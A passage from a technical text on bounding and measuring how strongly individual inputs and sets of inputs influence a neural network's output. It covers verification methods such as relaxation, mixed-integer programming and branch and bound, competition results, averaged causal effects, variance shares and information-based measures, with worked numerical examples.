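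To cover a large set of inputs, the method cuts it into small cubes, runs the network at the centre of each, and widens each output by the sensitivity in both directions. This extends the sweep with a slope allowance to many dimensions. With cubes 0.1 wide, three features between 0 and 1 need 1,000 cubes, and ten features need ten billion. The method was applied to a robotic arm with two joints.

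Linear relaxation keeps the connection to the input that intervals throw away. If the sum $z$ entering a ReLU lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

$$\alpha z \;\leq\; \max(0, z) \;\leq\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. Because both bounds are linear, substituting them layer by layer gives linear functions of the inputs that bound the output from above and below.

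For $x_2$, the second unit's sum is never negative, so $h_2 = 10x_2$ exactly. The third unit's sum runs from −0.5 to 9.5, and with $\alpha = 1$ the bounds are

$$10x_2 - 0.5 \;\leq\; h_3 \;\leq\; 9.5x_2.$$

The difference $h_2 - h_3$ lies between $0.5x_2$ and 0.5, so the output lies between 0 and 0.5. The upper bound on the change is therefore 0.3, which equals the true maximum.

With $\alpha = 0$ the lower line for $h_3$ would be zero and the ceiling would go back to 9.8, so the choice of $\alpha$ matters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN, the verifier that came first, chooses these slopes by gradient ascent.

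### The global maximum as one optimisation problem

A quick upper bound on $G_i$ is the range of the output over all allowed inputs. In the example network, the output runs from 0 to 4.5, so no feature can have a global influence above 4.5. This bound is close to the global influence of $x_1$, which is 4, but far above that of $x_2$, which is 0.5. The gaps arise because the highest and lowest outputs occur in different contexts, whereas $G_i$ compares outputs in the same context.

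The remedy is to put two copies of the network into one problem and make them share every input except $x_i$:

$$\text{maximise } f(v, c) - f(w, c) \quad \text{over } v, w \in A_i \text{ and every allowed context } c.$$

No absolute value is necessary because $v$ and $w$ can be swapped. The solution gives $G_i$, along with the context and the two values that produce it.

To hand this to a standard solver, one writes each ReLU as a set of linear constraints and one variable $a$ that can only be 0 or 1. For a unit $h = \max(0, z)$ whose sum lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the constraints are

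$$h \geq 0, \qquad h \geq z, \qquad h \leq u\,a, \qquad h \leq z - l(1 - a).$$

If $a = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $h = z$, and the first then allows only $z \geq 0$. If $a = 0$, the first and third force $h = 0$, and the second then allows only $z \leq 0$. So $a$ indicates whether the unit is on. The rest of the network is already linear, so the result is a mixed-integer linear program.

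For $x_1$ in the example, the contributions of $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the same in both copies and cancel, leaving $4h_1$ in one copy minus $4h_1$ in the other. The solver sets $x_3 = 1$, $v = 1$ and $w = 0$ and returns 4.

The bounds $l$ and $u$ come from intervals or relaxation, and tight bounds help a great deal. A unit whose sum can't change sign needs no on-off variable. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses such a program for smaller networks, with bounds from its optimised relaxation. A solver that runs out of time still returns the value of its best solution so far and a proven limit on any better one, which are the two numbers to report.

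Specialised verifiers give yes-or-no results, so we use one to check whether the difference can exceed some threshold $t$. If it can, the verifier returns an example that raises the lower bound to at least $t$. If the verifier proves that it can't, $t$ becomes the new upper bound. Setting $t$ halfway between the bounds each time halves the gap, so ten checks reduce a gap of 0.9 to less than 0.001.

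Until recently, the competition's standard format could not express questions about two runs of one network. Ladner and colleagues list this among the shortcomings that led to version 2.0, released in 2026. The competition's new problems in that format include a set on monotonicity, the property that raising an input never lowers the output. Checking this property also requires comparing two runs. For older tools, one can merge the two copies of the network into a larger network that computes the difference between their outputs.

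### Working backwards from the output

Mazzucato and colleagues bound the same quantity for computer programs by starting from the outputs. They divide the possible outputs into "buckets" and, for each bucket, compute a set that contains every input leading to it. They then remove the feature of interest from the description of each set. If two of the resulting sets overlap, changing the feature may move the output from one bucket to the other in some context. The bound is the widest span of outputs covered by buckets whose sets overlap.

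In the landing alarm example, ignoring the speed leaves only the misaligned angle in the set for risk 3 and only the aligned angle in the sets for risks 0, 1 and 2. These last three sets overlap, so changing the speed can change the risk by up to 2. Ignoring the angle leaves every speed in the set for risk 3 and speed 1 in the set for risk 0. Both sets contain speed 1, so changing the angle can change the risk by 3.

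Both answers are exact, but the approximation fails when the angle can vary continuously from −4 to 4. The highest risk then occurs at both ends of the range. The analysis describes input sets by convex shapes, and any convex shape that contains both ends also contains the middle, so the analysis returns 3 for both inputs. Splitting the range at 0 and analysing each half separately again gives 3 for the angle and 2 for the speed.

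Upper bounds can also rank inputs in the wrong order. For the holiday program, the analysis gives upper bounds of 1,709 euros for the flight, 1,099 for the accommodation and 999 for the number of friends, although the number of friends has slightly more influence than the accommodation. The flight's bound is 835 euros above its exact influence of 874, and the 100-euro width of the buckets explains less than 200 euros of that difference.

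One set of results looks wrong. In the reconstruction of the Reinhart and Rogoff calculation, a single British figure can move the average by 2.5 percentage points, but its published upper bound is 2. A sound upper bound can't be below the true value. The bounds for Portugal and the United States also differ, at 5 and 3, even though both countries enter the formula in the same way, with three observations each. The most likely explanation seems to be an error in the tool or the table, which would not affect the theory, because the theory comes with a proof. The main evaluation covers four short programs, none of which is a neural network.

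Ochnio and de Angelis (2025), in *Forward Sweep Interval Sensitivity in Neural Network Functional Approximation*, use intervals to calculate a sensitivity index instead of a bound. They divide one variable's range into $N$ pieces, leave the others at full range, and compute an interval for the output on each piece. If the pieces are equally wide, the index is

$$S_i = 1 - \frac{\text{average width of the output interval over the pieces}}{\text{width of the output interval over the full range}}.$$

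The index is 0 if narrowing the variable leaves the output interval as wide as before, and it approaches 1 if narrowing shrinks that interval to nearly a single value. Multiplying the output by ten leaves the index unchanged, so the index doesn't measure how far the output can move.

The index can also be misleading when it is computed with interval propagation. With 20 pieces and exact output ranges, the index in the example network is 0.42 for $x_1$ and 0.11 for $x_2$, consistent with their global influences of 4 and 0.5. With plain interval propagation, it is 0.08 for $x_1$ and 0.79 for $x_2$. Interval propagation treats $h_2$ and $h_3$ as independent, which inflates the full output range from 4.5 to 23.5. Narrowing $x_2$ removes most of that error, which makes $x_2$ look important.

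Ochnio and de Angelis varied a network's weights and biases rather than its inputs. They tested a network with five ReLU units, trained to approximate a cubic curve, and let each of its 16 parameters vary by 1 in either direction, using 30 pieces. No parameter had an index of zero across the whole curve, so they concluded that none was redundant.

### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers start with a relaxation and split the problem when the relaxation is too loose, a strategy called branch and bound. The version of the example network with a fourth unit shows why splitting helps. For $x_2$ at the usual input, the output's true range is 0 to 0.5, but the best choices of $\alpha$ prove only that it stays between −0.9 and 0.95, bounds that allow a change of up to 1.1.

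We now split the problem according to whether $h_3$ is off or on. If it's off, then $x_2$ is at most 0.05, $h_4$ is also off, and the output is $10x_2$, which lies between 0 and 0.5. If it's on, then $h_3 = 10x_2 - 0.5$ exactly, only $h_4$ still needs a relaxation, and the bounds are again 0 and 0.5. This single split reduces the ceiling from 1.1 to the true value of 0.3.

A search for the maximum can drop any subproblem whose upper bound is below the largest change already found. The highest upper bound among the remaining subproblems is an upper bound on the maximum, so stopping early still gives a valid bound. But each split can double the number of subproblems.

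In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues apply the process to a network with two inputs whose output should never fall below −2.5. The first relaxation allows the output to fall 2.1 below this limit, but the network's actual output for the proposed input meets the requirement, so this is a false alarm. After one split, both halves still raise false alarms. After a second round of splitting, the relaxation proves two of the four quarters safe, raises another false alarm in the third, and finds a real violation in the fourth.

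The Oliva method first visits the subproblems that look most likely to contain a violation. In a test with 690 problems, it was up to 25 times faster than existing methods on networks for handwritten digits and up to 80 times faster on networks for small colour photographs. The gains were largest when a violation existed. When computing a maximum, this ordering should speed up finding the lower bound more than the upper bound, because proving that no larger change exists requires dealing with every subproblem, regardless of order.

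One can also split the feature's range instead of the units' states, as Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022) do in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* for image properties such as brightness or hue. A change in brightness shifts all the pixels together, so giving each pixel an independent interval would include images in which some pixels get brighter and others darker. This would cause many false alarms, for the same reason that intervals failed on $h_2$ and $h_3$.

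Their system, VeeP, proves one stretch of the range at a time and uses each attempt to choose the length of the next stretch. They observed that once a stretch is long enough to be difficult to prove, the proof time grows roughly as $e^{\beta\delta}$ with its length $\delta$. The length proved per second is then proportional to $\delta e^{-\beta\delta}$, which is greatest at $\delta = 1/\beta$, unless the proof fails at that length.

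VeeP measures how far a feature can move before the predicted class changes, not the largest change in the output, but its way of reporting results is a good example to follow. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compare the range they can prove safe with the smallest change they found that causes a misclassification. With a 90-minute limit, VeeP proved on average at least 96% of the largest range that could be safe, and took 29 minutes. Ordinary branch and bound reached 74% in 54 minutes, and splitting the range into equal parts reached 73% in 62 minutes. The tests included AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier.

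### Hardness and scale

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Xiang and colleagues note, so no known method is fast on every network. It is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle such as 3-SAT, in which one chooses true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test problems that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables as networks.

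The same idea shows that computing $G_i$ exactly is hard. Each variable becomes an input $x_j$ between 0 and 1. The quantity $x_j - \max(0,\; 2x_j - 1)$ is zero only if $x_j$ is 0 or 1. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the quantity $\max(0,\; x_C - x_A - x_B)$ for the clause "A or B or not C" is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it's true. Let $P$ be the sum of all these quantities, which is zero only for a solution of the puzzle. The network has one more input $s$ between 0 and 1, and its output is $\max(0,\; s - P)$. Moving $s$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1 only where $P = 0$. The global influence of $s$ is therefore 1 if the puzzle has a solution and less than 1 if it doesn't.

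The problem is hard because of the number of contexts. In a single context, the upper bound on the number of breakpoints grows only polynomially with layer width for a fixed number of layers. The problem is also this hard only in the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier.

The competition gives an idea of what is feasible. Its regular track had 16 sets of problems in 2025 and 24 in 2026, when the sets contained 3,373 problems. Each problem had a time limit, typically between twenty seconds and several minutes, on a single rented machine. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026 and settled 3,164 of the problems (94%), finding a violation in 1,182 and a proof in 1,982.

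The 2026 networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs. Some of its 18 problems allow only one pixel to change, which is close to computing that pixel's local influence. The totals don't show how many of the 18 were solved, so 138 million parameters is the largest size attempted, but not necessarily the largest solved. The transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are all small. The two in the dedicated image-classification set have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the set's designers simplified them to make verification possible.

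Factors other than size also affect how hard a network is to verify. One set of problems in the competition uses six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. When preparing this set, its proposer gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems, and 5% timed out. The share was 6.6% for one network and 14.3% for a wider version of it. Another set uses existing networks, rewritten so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. A verifier may therefore fail to prove a tight ceiling because of how a network is written rather than how much influence its inputs have.

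Much of the recent progress has been in splitting. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues call verification "NP-complete and slow" and speed it up by removing parts of the input set that the bounds have already dealt with. Kaulen and colleagues report that this method more than halved both the problem size and the running time on one family of control problems.

The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, suggest that lower bounds are much easier to get than upper bounds. It runs a gradient search, then tries a linear relaxation, and stops if neither settles the question. In 2026 it found 1,007 violations to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Unlike the winner, it ran without a graphics processor, so the missing splits do not explain all of the difference.

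A lower bound is also easier for someone else to check than an upper bound, because they can run the network on the two inputs and subtract the outputs. An upper bound depends on the verifier being free of errors. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Rounding is a further complication, because a proof usually treats the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer that runs it rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues list requiring verifiers to prove their negative answers as a longer-term goal.

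## Measures that average over the other inputs

The global maximum $G_i$ can come from a single odd context, and it is hard to compute because it requires a search through all possible contexts. We can avoid both problems by first averaging the output over contexts, then finding the feature value that moves this average the most. This answers a different question, such as how far applicants' average score would move if a bank entered the same default value in one field for all of them. The largest possible change in one applicant's score is not much help with that.

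### The interventional curve

The mean output after setting feature $i$ to $v$, while the other features vary as they do in some population of contexts, is

$$m_i(v) = E[f \mid \text{do}(x_i = v)].$$

Plotting this quantity against $v$ gives the interventional curve. To estimate one point on it, we take a sample of records, set feature $i$ to $v in every record, run the network on all of them and average the outputs. Statisticians have long drawn the same curve for all kinds of predictive models and call it a "partial dependence plot".

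Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the average causal effect (ACE) as the height of this curve above a baseline $b_i$:

$$\text{ACE}_i(v) = m_i(v) - b_i.$$

Their baseline is the average height of the curve when $v$ is uniform over the allowed range, since without further information an experimenter is equally likely to choose any value. Someone with a natural reference value, such as a normal blood pressure, could use the curve's height at that value instead. Changing the baseline can change the largest absolute ACE but not the difference between the curve's highest and lowest points, which makes the difference safer to compare between reports.

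Suppose the inputs of the example network are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If we set $x_1$ to $v$, the first unit is on whenever $x_3$ exceeds $1 - v$, and its average output is

$$\int_{1-v}^{1} (v + x_3 - 1)\, dx_3 = \frac{v^2}{2}.$$

Multiplying by the output weight of 4 and adding the average contribution of $x_2$, which is 0.4875, gives $m_1(v) = 2v^2 + 0.4875$. This curve's average height is $2/3 + 0.4875$, so the ACE is $2v^2 - 2/3$. It runs from $-2/3$ at $v = 0$ to $4/3$ at $v = 1$.

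| Feature | Highest minus lowest point of the curve | Largest absolute ACE | $G_i$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 4/3 | 4 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.4875 | 0.5 |
| $x_3$ | 2 | 4/3 | 4 |

The range of the curve can't exceed $G_i$ as long as all the contexts in the average are allowed, because the difference between any two points on the curve is an average of individual differences, none larger than $G_i$. Apart from sampling error, any such plot therefore gives a lower bound on $G_i$. The bound can be very loose. In the earlier case where $x_3$ is 0.1 in all but one of 1,000 records, the curve for $x_1$ rises by only 0.404.

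### Effects that cancel

Averaging can also hide a feature that matters in every context. Take the small network

$$f = x_1 + x_2 - 2\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

and let each input be either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, a function known as "exclusive or". Changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when $x_2 = 0$ and lowers it by 1 when $x_2 = 1$. If $x_2$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the mean output is 1/2 after both interventions on $x_1$. The curve is flat and the ACE is zero everywhere.

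Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that a feature with a constant curve has a causal effect of zero at every value. That is true of the average effect, but here the individual effect of changing $x_1$ is never zero.

One remedy is to swap the order of the two operations, finding the gap between the highest and lowest output in each context and then averaging the gaps. This gives 1 for the exclusive-or network. In the example network it gives 2 for $x_1$, the same as the range of the curve, because raising $x_1$ never lowers the output, so 0 and 1 produce the lowest and highest outputs in every context. The order matters only if the values that produce the lowest and highest outputs differ between contexts. Plotting the curves for a few dozen records alongside their average is a quick way to check whether they do.

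### Approximating the average

Chattopadhyay and colleagues give two reasons for not estimating the curve by running the network on the whole dataset. Each value of $v$ would need one run per record, and the estimate would have a high variance when there are many features. Only the first reason is convincing, because the error of a sample mean depends on the spread of the outputs and the number of records, whatever the number of features. For $x_1 = 1$ in the example network, 1,000 random contexts give a standard error of about 0.04.

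Their alternative is a second-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the network by a quadratic function near the average input. Let $\mu$ be the vector of feature means, with the $i$th entry replaced by $v$. Then

$$m_i(v) \approx f(\mu) + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j \partial x_k}(\mu)\, \text{Cov}(x_j, x_k),$$

where every covariance involving feature $i$ is zero, because the intervention holds that feature constant. The first-order terms vanish because deviations from a mean average to zero. The formula is exact if the output is at most quadratic in the other features.

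The means and covariances come from the training data. This is valid if no input causes another, because setting one input then doesn't change the distribution of the others. The inputs may still share a hidden common cause, as neighbouring pixels do.

After computing $m_i(v)$ at evenly spaced values, the method fits a polynomial to the results, using Bayesian model selection to choose the degree. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this polynomial a causal regressor. Integrating it over the allowed range gives the baseline, and the polynomial's predictive variance indicates where the fit needs more points. Computing the ACE of any value then takes one evaluation of the polynomial rather than another pass over the network.

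The matrix of second derivatives is slow to compute for networks with many inputs, so the method approximates the whole second-order term by slightly shifting the average input along the main directions of variation in the data. On a network with four hidden layers trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this reduced the time per computation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04.

### Where the Taylor step fails

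The derivation assumes smooth activation functions. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they don't exist. The correction term disappears, and the method simply runs the network on the average input with one feature changed. These are the results for $x_1$ in the example network:

| $v$ | True $m_1(v)$ | Taylor approximation |
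| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.5 |

The approximation is nearly right at the two ends and off by half in the middle, and it can be much worse. If the first unit switched on only when $x_1 + x_3$ exceeded 1.5, it would stay off for every value of $x_1$ with $x_3$ fixed at its mean of 0.5. The approximation would then be a flat line, although the true curve would rise by 0.5 and $G_1$ would be 2.

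The faster version has another problem near a kink, because it divides by the square of a step of one millionth. At $v = 0.5$ the average input lies exactly on the kink of the first unit, and the formula returns about 577,000 instead of 0.99. This will happen for few inputs. A step of one standard deviation gives 1.08, which suggests that a much larger step would work better for ReLU networks.

The published accuracy check doesn't address any of this. It compares the fast second-order term with the exact second-order term on the MNIST network, and the two agree almost perfectly. This validates the shortcut but not the Taylor expansion. Testing the expansion would require comparing the approximation with a plain average over the data.

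### The experiments

The first experiment uses the Iris data, in which four measurements of a flower predict its species. The curves show that small petals favour the species setosa, medium petals versicolor and large petals virginica. A decision tree trained on the same data splits on petal width at similar values. The network has ReLU units, which violate the smoothness assumption. Unless its output layer is smooth (a softmax, for instance), the curves therefore describe only what happens to an average flower. The dataset has only 150 flowers, so averaging over them directly would have been easy.

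Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare their method with integrated gradients on two further datasets. One is the set of artificial sequences from the first section, where only the first three numbers carry information about the class. They make a saliency map by giving each position the ACE of its value in the sequence. The first position scores 0.48, the second about 0.7 and the third zero. Integrated gradients gives 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2 for the same positions.

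The ACE of zero agrees with the replacement test. But in that test the first position mattered far more than the second, while the ACE ranks the second above the first. Integrated gradients ranks them in the same order as the test. The test therefore supports the ACE on the zero and integrated gradients on the order. The ACE's ranking does not contradict the test, because the test counts flipped predictions and the ACE is computed from mean outputs.

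The other comparison uses flight recordings released by NASA. A recurrent network predicts a plane's trajectory and receives its own predictions as later inputs, so an intervention on one moment changes the inputs that follow. The method therefore reruns the trajectories after each intervention and recalculates the means and covariances. In one flight, a slippery runway had prevented the pilot from braking in time. The map for that flight shows strong effects of the plane's acceleration, pitch and roll over the preceding seven seconds on its sideways acceleration, which agrees with the flight recorder report. The map for a normal flight shows no particular pattern. With integrated gradients, the maps for the two flights look much alike. This result is encouraging, but it is based on a visual comparison of only two flights.

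In the last experiment, the right answer is partly known in advance. The network generates images of digits from ten variables that select the digit and ten that control its style. The averages are computed by random sampling, without a Taylor approximation. They indicate that each digit variable brightens the pixels where its digit appears, one style variable rotates the digit, another scales it, and the other style variables have no visible effect. Inspecting generated images leads to the same conclusions. The experiment does not include a comparison with integrated gradients.

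A feature's ACE depends only on that feature's own value, not on the rest of the record, which limits its use as an explanation of a single decision. None of these experiments tests this limitation. In the example network, $x_3 = 0.5$ gets an ACE of $-1/6$ at every input, including those where $x_1 = 0$ and changing $x_3$ can't affect the output.

### Shares of the variance

Variance-based sensitivity analysis replaces the highest and lowest points of the curve with its variance. If the inputs are independent, the first-order share of feature $i$, often called its Sobol index, is

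$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}(m_i(x_i))}{\text{Var}(f)}.$$

In the example network, $x_1$ and $x_3$ each have a share of 40%, and $x_2$ has 0.4%. The remaining 20% comes from the interaction of $x_1$ and $x_3$. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats such shares as the causal contributions of independent inputs. It divides the interaction shares among the inputs by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging the variance each one adds, which gives $x_1$ and $x_3$ just under 50% each.

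A flat curve has no variance, so $S_i$ misses the exclusive-or network just as the ACE does. The cure is again to change the order. We hold the context fixed, compute the variance of the output as only feature $i$ varies, and then average over contexts:

$$V_i = E_{x_{-i}}\left[\text{Var}_{x_i}\, f(x_i, x_{-i})\right].$$

This expected variance is at most $G_i^2/4$. In a context where the output has a gap of $g$, every output is within $g/2$ of the gap's midpoint, so the mean squared distance from the midpoint is at most $g^2/4$. The variance is no larger than this, because the mean squared distance from a point is smallest when that point is the mean. Since $g \leq G_i$ in every context, the average variance over contexts is at most $G_i^2/4$.

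Rearranging the inequality gives a lower bound on the global maximum, $G_i \geq 2\sqrt{V_i}$. For the exclusive-or network, $V_1$ is 1/4 and the bound is 1, which equals $G_1$. For $x_1$ in the example network, $V_1$ is 0.53 and the bound is 1.46, weaker than the lower bound of 2 we got from the curve. It takes little work to compute both bounds and keep the larger. Neither is an upper bound, because a feature that moves the output by 4 in only one context out of a thousand has a $V_i$ of at most 0.004.

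### A test on image concepts

Variance shares can measure the influence of concepts as well as pixels. Concepts are labelled properties of an image or its subject, such as a ruler in a photograph of a mole or the sex of a patient. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) study them in *ICON decomposition* to detect shortcuts, where a network relies, for example, on the ruler instead of the mole.

ICON itself records the activations of one layer on a set of labelled images, without intervening, and finds combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of activations. It then splits the layer's variance among the concepts. If two concepts could explain the same share, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes more. Any variance that the concepts can't explain linearly remains as an unexplained share.

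To test ICON, Rane and colleagues need to know the right answer, and for this they use interventions. A simulator draws small images whose 16 attributes depend on known causes. The true importance of a concept $z$ for a layer $H$ is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(E[H \mid \text{do}(z)])}{\text{Var}(H)},$$

which is the first-order share with a whole layer in place of the output. Because the causes are independent of one another, ordinary averages over images with a given $z$ equal the interventional averages, so nobody has to redraw any images. Of the 100 concepts, 85 have no causal path into the image and a true importance of exactly zero. Many of these are nevertheless correlated with concepts that do.

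The error is the proportion of the total importance that a method assigns to the wrong concepts. These are the medians or means reported over 90 trained networks:

| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven other methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON is clearly better inside the network, where it mostly avoids assigning importance to concepts that are merely correlated with important ones. A linear probe scores a concept by how well it can be predicted from the layer. When an irrelevant concept's correlation with a relevant one rises from 0 to 0.6, the probe's score for the irrelevant concept is multiplied by 8 to 12, and ICON's by at most 1.2. But an older regression measure does slightly better than ICON at the output, which is what matters for an audit of input influence.

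The ground truth has the same weakness as the ACE. Rane and colleagues state that it does not credit interactions to any single variable. If two concepts influenced the output only through an exclusive-or, the ground truth would give both an importance of zero, and a method that correctly flagged them as influential would lose points.

They also insert a fake microscope border into photographs of skin lesions. When no training image had the border, ICON gave it less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, however strongly it correlated with melanoma in the test images. As the border became more common among the melanomas used for training, its importance at the output rose to 43%.

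### Influence in bits

Information measures depend on how well someone who sees only the output could tell which value the feature had been set to. The mutual information between feature $i$ and the output $Y$ is

$$I(x_i; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid x_i), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y).$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the difference is how much knowing $x_i$ reduces uncertainty about the output. Mutual information generally measures only association, but it measures causal influence if the experimenter sets $x_i$ at random, because then nothing else can explain the relation between $x_i$ and the output.

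O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, prefer such a measure because the ACE captures only changes in the mean. Suppose the output is $a$ or $-a$ with equal probability, depending on the context. The mean output is zero whether $a$ is set to 0 or to 1, so the ACE is zero. But $a$ can be recovered from the output, which is 0 when $a$ is 0 and either 1 or $-1$ when $a$ is 1, so the information is one bit.

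The amount of information depends on how often the experimenter chooses each value. Effective information uses the distribution with maximum entropy, which for a finite list of values means choosing each equally often. Channel capacity, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, uses whichever distribution $p$ makes the information largest:

$$C_i = \max_{p(x_i)} I(x_i; Y).$$

Suppose a network outputs 1 only if both of its binary inputs are 1, and let $x_2$ be a fair coin toss. If we choose $x_1 = 1$ half the time, the output is 1 with probability 1/4, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. The output is certain when $x_1 = 0$ and has one bit of entropy when $x_1 = 1$, so the remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits. The effective information is therefore 0.311 bits. The capacity is the maximum over all probabilities of choosing $x_1 = 1$. It is $0.722 - 0.4 = 0.322$ bits, reached when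 that probability is 0.4. The best probability is below one half because the output is less predictable when $x_1 = 1$ than when $x_1 = 0$.

Capacity is a maximum over interventions, like $L_i$ and $G_i$, but it counts distinguishable outcomes rather than measuring distance. In a single known context, the feature's value determines the output of a deterministic network, so the capacity is the logarithm of the number of outputs the feature can produce. In the landing alarm, the speed has a capacity of $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits when the aircraft is aligned, and the angle has a capacity of one bit at any fixed speed. Counting risk levels ranks the two inputs in the same order. When the context is unknown, capacity can also miss effects that cancel. In the exclusive-or network, the two outputs are equally likely whatever value we give $x_1$, so the capacity is zero, but it is one bit if we also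 observe $x_2$.

If the output equals a continuous input $x$, reading it to ten binary digits gives ten bits of information about $x$, and reading it with unlimited precision gives infinitely many. The information is also infinite if the output is $x/1000$, so the measure can't distinguish a strong influence from a weak one. One has to limit the precision, either by sorting the values into bins or by adding noise.

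Random contexts can supply the noise. If we fix $x_2$ in the example network and let $x_1$ and $x_3$ vary uniformly, the information between $x_1$ and the output is exactly half a bit. If we also fix $x_3$ at any value above zero, the information becomes infinite. The information doesn't depend on the size of the effect in either case. For example, reducing the output weight from 4 to 0.004 would leave the half bit unchanged but cut $G_1$ by a factor of a thousand.

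### Effective information between layers

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, measured the effective information of the connections between neighbouring layers. They set all the units of one layer to independent random values, sorted the activations of both layers into bins, and computed the mutual information. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the width of a layer. With 8 bins per unit, six units have about 262,000 joint states. They therefore used tiny networks, and for MNIST they shrank the images to 5 × 5 pixels and kept only five of the ten digits.

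In three training runs on each of two datasets, effective information changed most while the training error was falling fastest, and stayed roughly flat once the networks had begun to overfit. It hardly changed in redundant hidden layers. Marrow and colleagues suggested that measuring it could help explain why networks generalise, but they tested only two small tasks, so this remained a hypothesis.

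They also reject the objection that the information in a deterministic system is infinite, arguing that it would require infinitely many bins and that the values appear to converge. This is only partly right. For a single connection that copies its input, 8 bins give 3 bits and 64 bins give 6, and the information keeps growing as bins are added. The supplement to the paper's preprint does show convergence for a layer of 30 units feeding 30 others, but it sums the information between individual pairs of units. For any one pair, the other 29 inputs act as noise, which keeps the information finite.

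Their results for a single connection show how far information can differ from maximal influence. With a sigmoid activation, a smooth function that levels off at 0 and 1, effective information peaks at a weight of about 2.72, then declines because larger weights push most inputs onto the flat parts of the curve. The largest change in the output, however, keeps growing with the weight. If the input runs from 0 to 1, this change is 0.44 at a weight of 2.72 and approaches 0.5 at larger weights.

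## Influence of several inputs together

Ranking features by their separate influences can be misleading about their joint influence. At the input $(0.4, 0.02, 0.5)$, changing $x_1$ alone can change the example network's output by at most 2, and changing $x_3$ alone can change it by at most 1.6. Setting both to 1 raises the output from 0.2 to 4.2, a change of 4, which is more than the sum of the separate maxima, 3.6.

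Raising $x_1$ to 1 adds 2 to the output. Raising $x_3$ to 1 then adds another 2 instead of 1.6, because the first unit is already on. This accounts for the extra 0.4. When $x_1$ stays at 0.4, the first 0.1 of the increase in $x_3$ only brings that unit to its threshold.

Features can also have no separate influence at all and a large joint one. Take the function

$$f = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

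with inputs that are either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if at least one input is on, a function known as OR. When both inputs are on, switching off either one leaves the output at 1, so both have a local influence of zero. Switching off both changes the output to 0. A classifier that recognised a truck by either its wheels or its cab would behave like this, and a ranking of single features would put the wheels and the cab at the bottom.

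When both inputs are off, the sum of their separate influences is instead higher than their joint influence. Either input alone can change the output by 1, and the two together can also change it by only 1.

### The maximal influence of a set

The definition of local maximal influence extends directly to a set $S$ of features:

$$L_S(x) = \max_{v_S} \left| f(v_S, x_{-S}) - f(x) \right|,$$

where $v_S$ runs over all combinations of allowed values for the features in $S$, and the features outside $S$ keep their values. In the example network, the sets with more than one member have these influences:

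| Set | $L_S$ at $(0.4, 0.02, 0.5)$ | Sum of the separate influences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 4 | 3.6 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Adding a feature to a set never lowers the set's influence, because the new feature can always stay at its current value. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) states the same property for the range of possible outputs. Most of the algorithms below depend on this property.

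The set of all features therefore always has the greatest influence, so looking for the most influential set makes sense only with a limit on its size. Even then there are far too many sets to try. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which form about 307,000 pairs, $2 \times 10^{22}$ sets of ten, and $10^{236}$ sets in total. Discarding every input that has no influence on its own would shorten the search, but it would also discard both inputs of the OR function.

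Any joint change can be made one feature at a time, and each step changes the output by at most that feature's global influence $G_i$, whatever the values of the other features. So $L_S(x)$ is at most the sum of $G_i$ over the features in $S$, provided that the intermediate inputs are allowed. If an auditor proves that $G_i = 0$ for both sex and postcode, then changing the two together can't affect the output either, which doesn't follow if only their local influences are zero.

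### Explanations with a guarantee

Another approach is to look for a large set of features with little influence and report the remaining features as a verified explanation. Wu and colleagues define a verified explanation as a set of features such that, if they keep their values, no change of up to $\epsilon$ in the other features can change the output by more than a tolerance $\delta$. For a classifier, the predicted class must stay the same.

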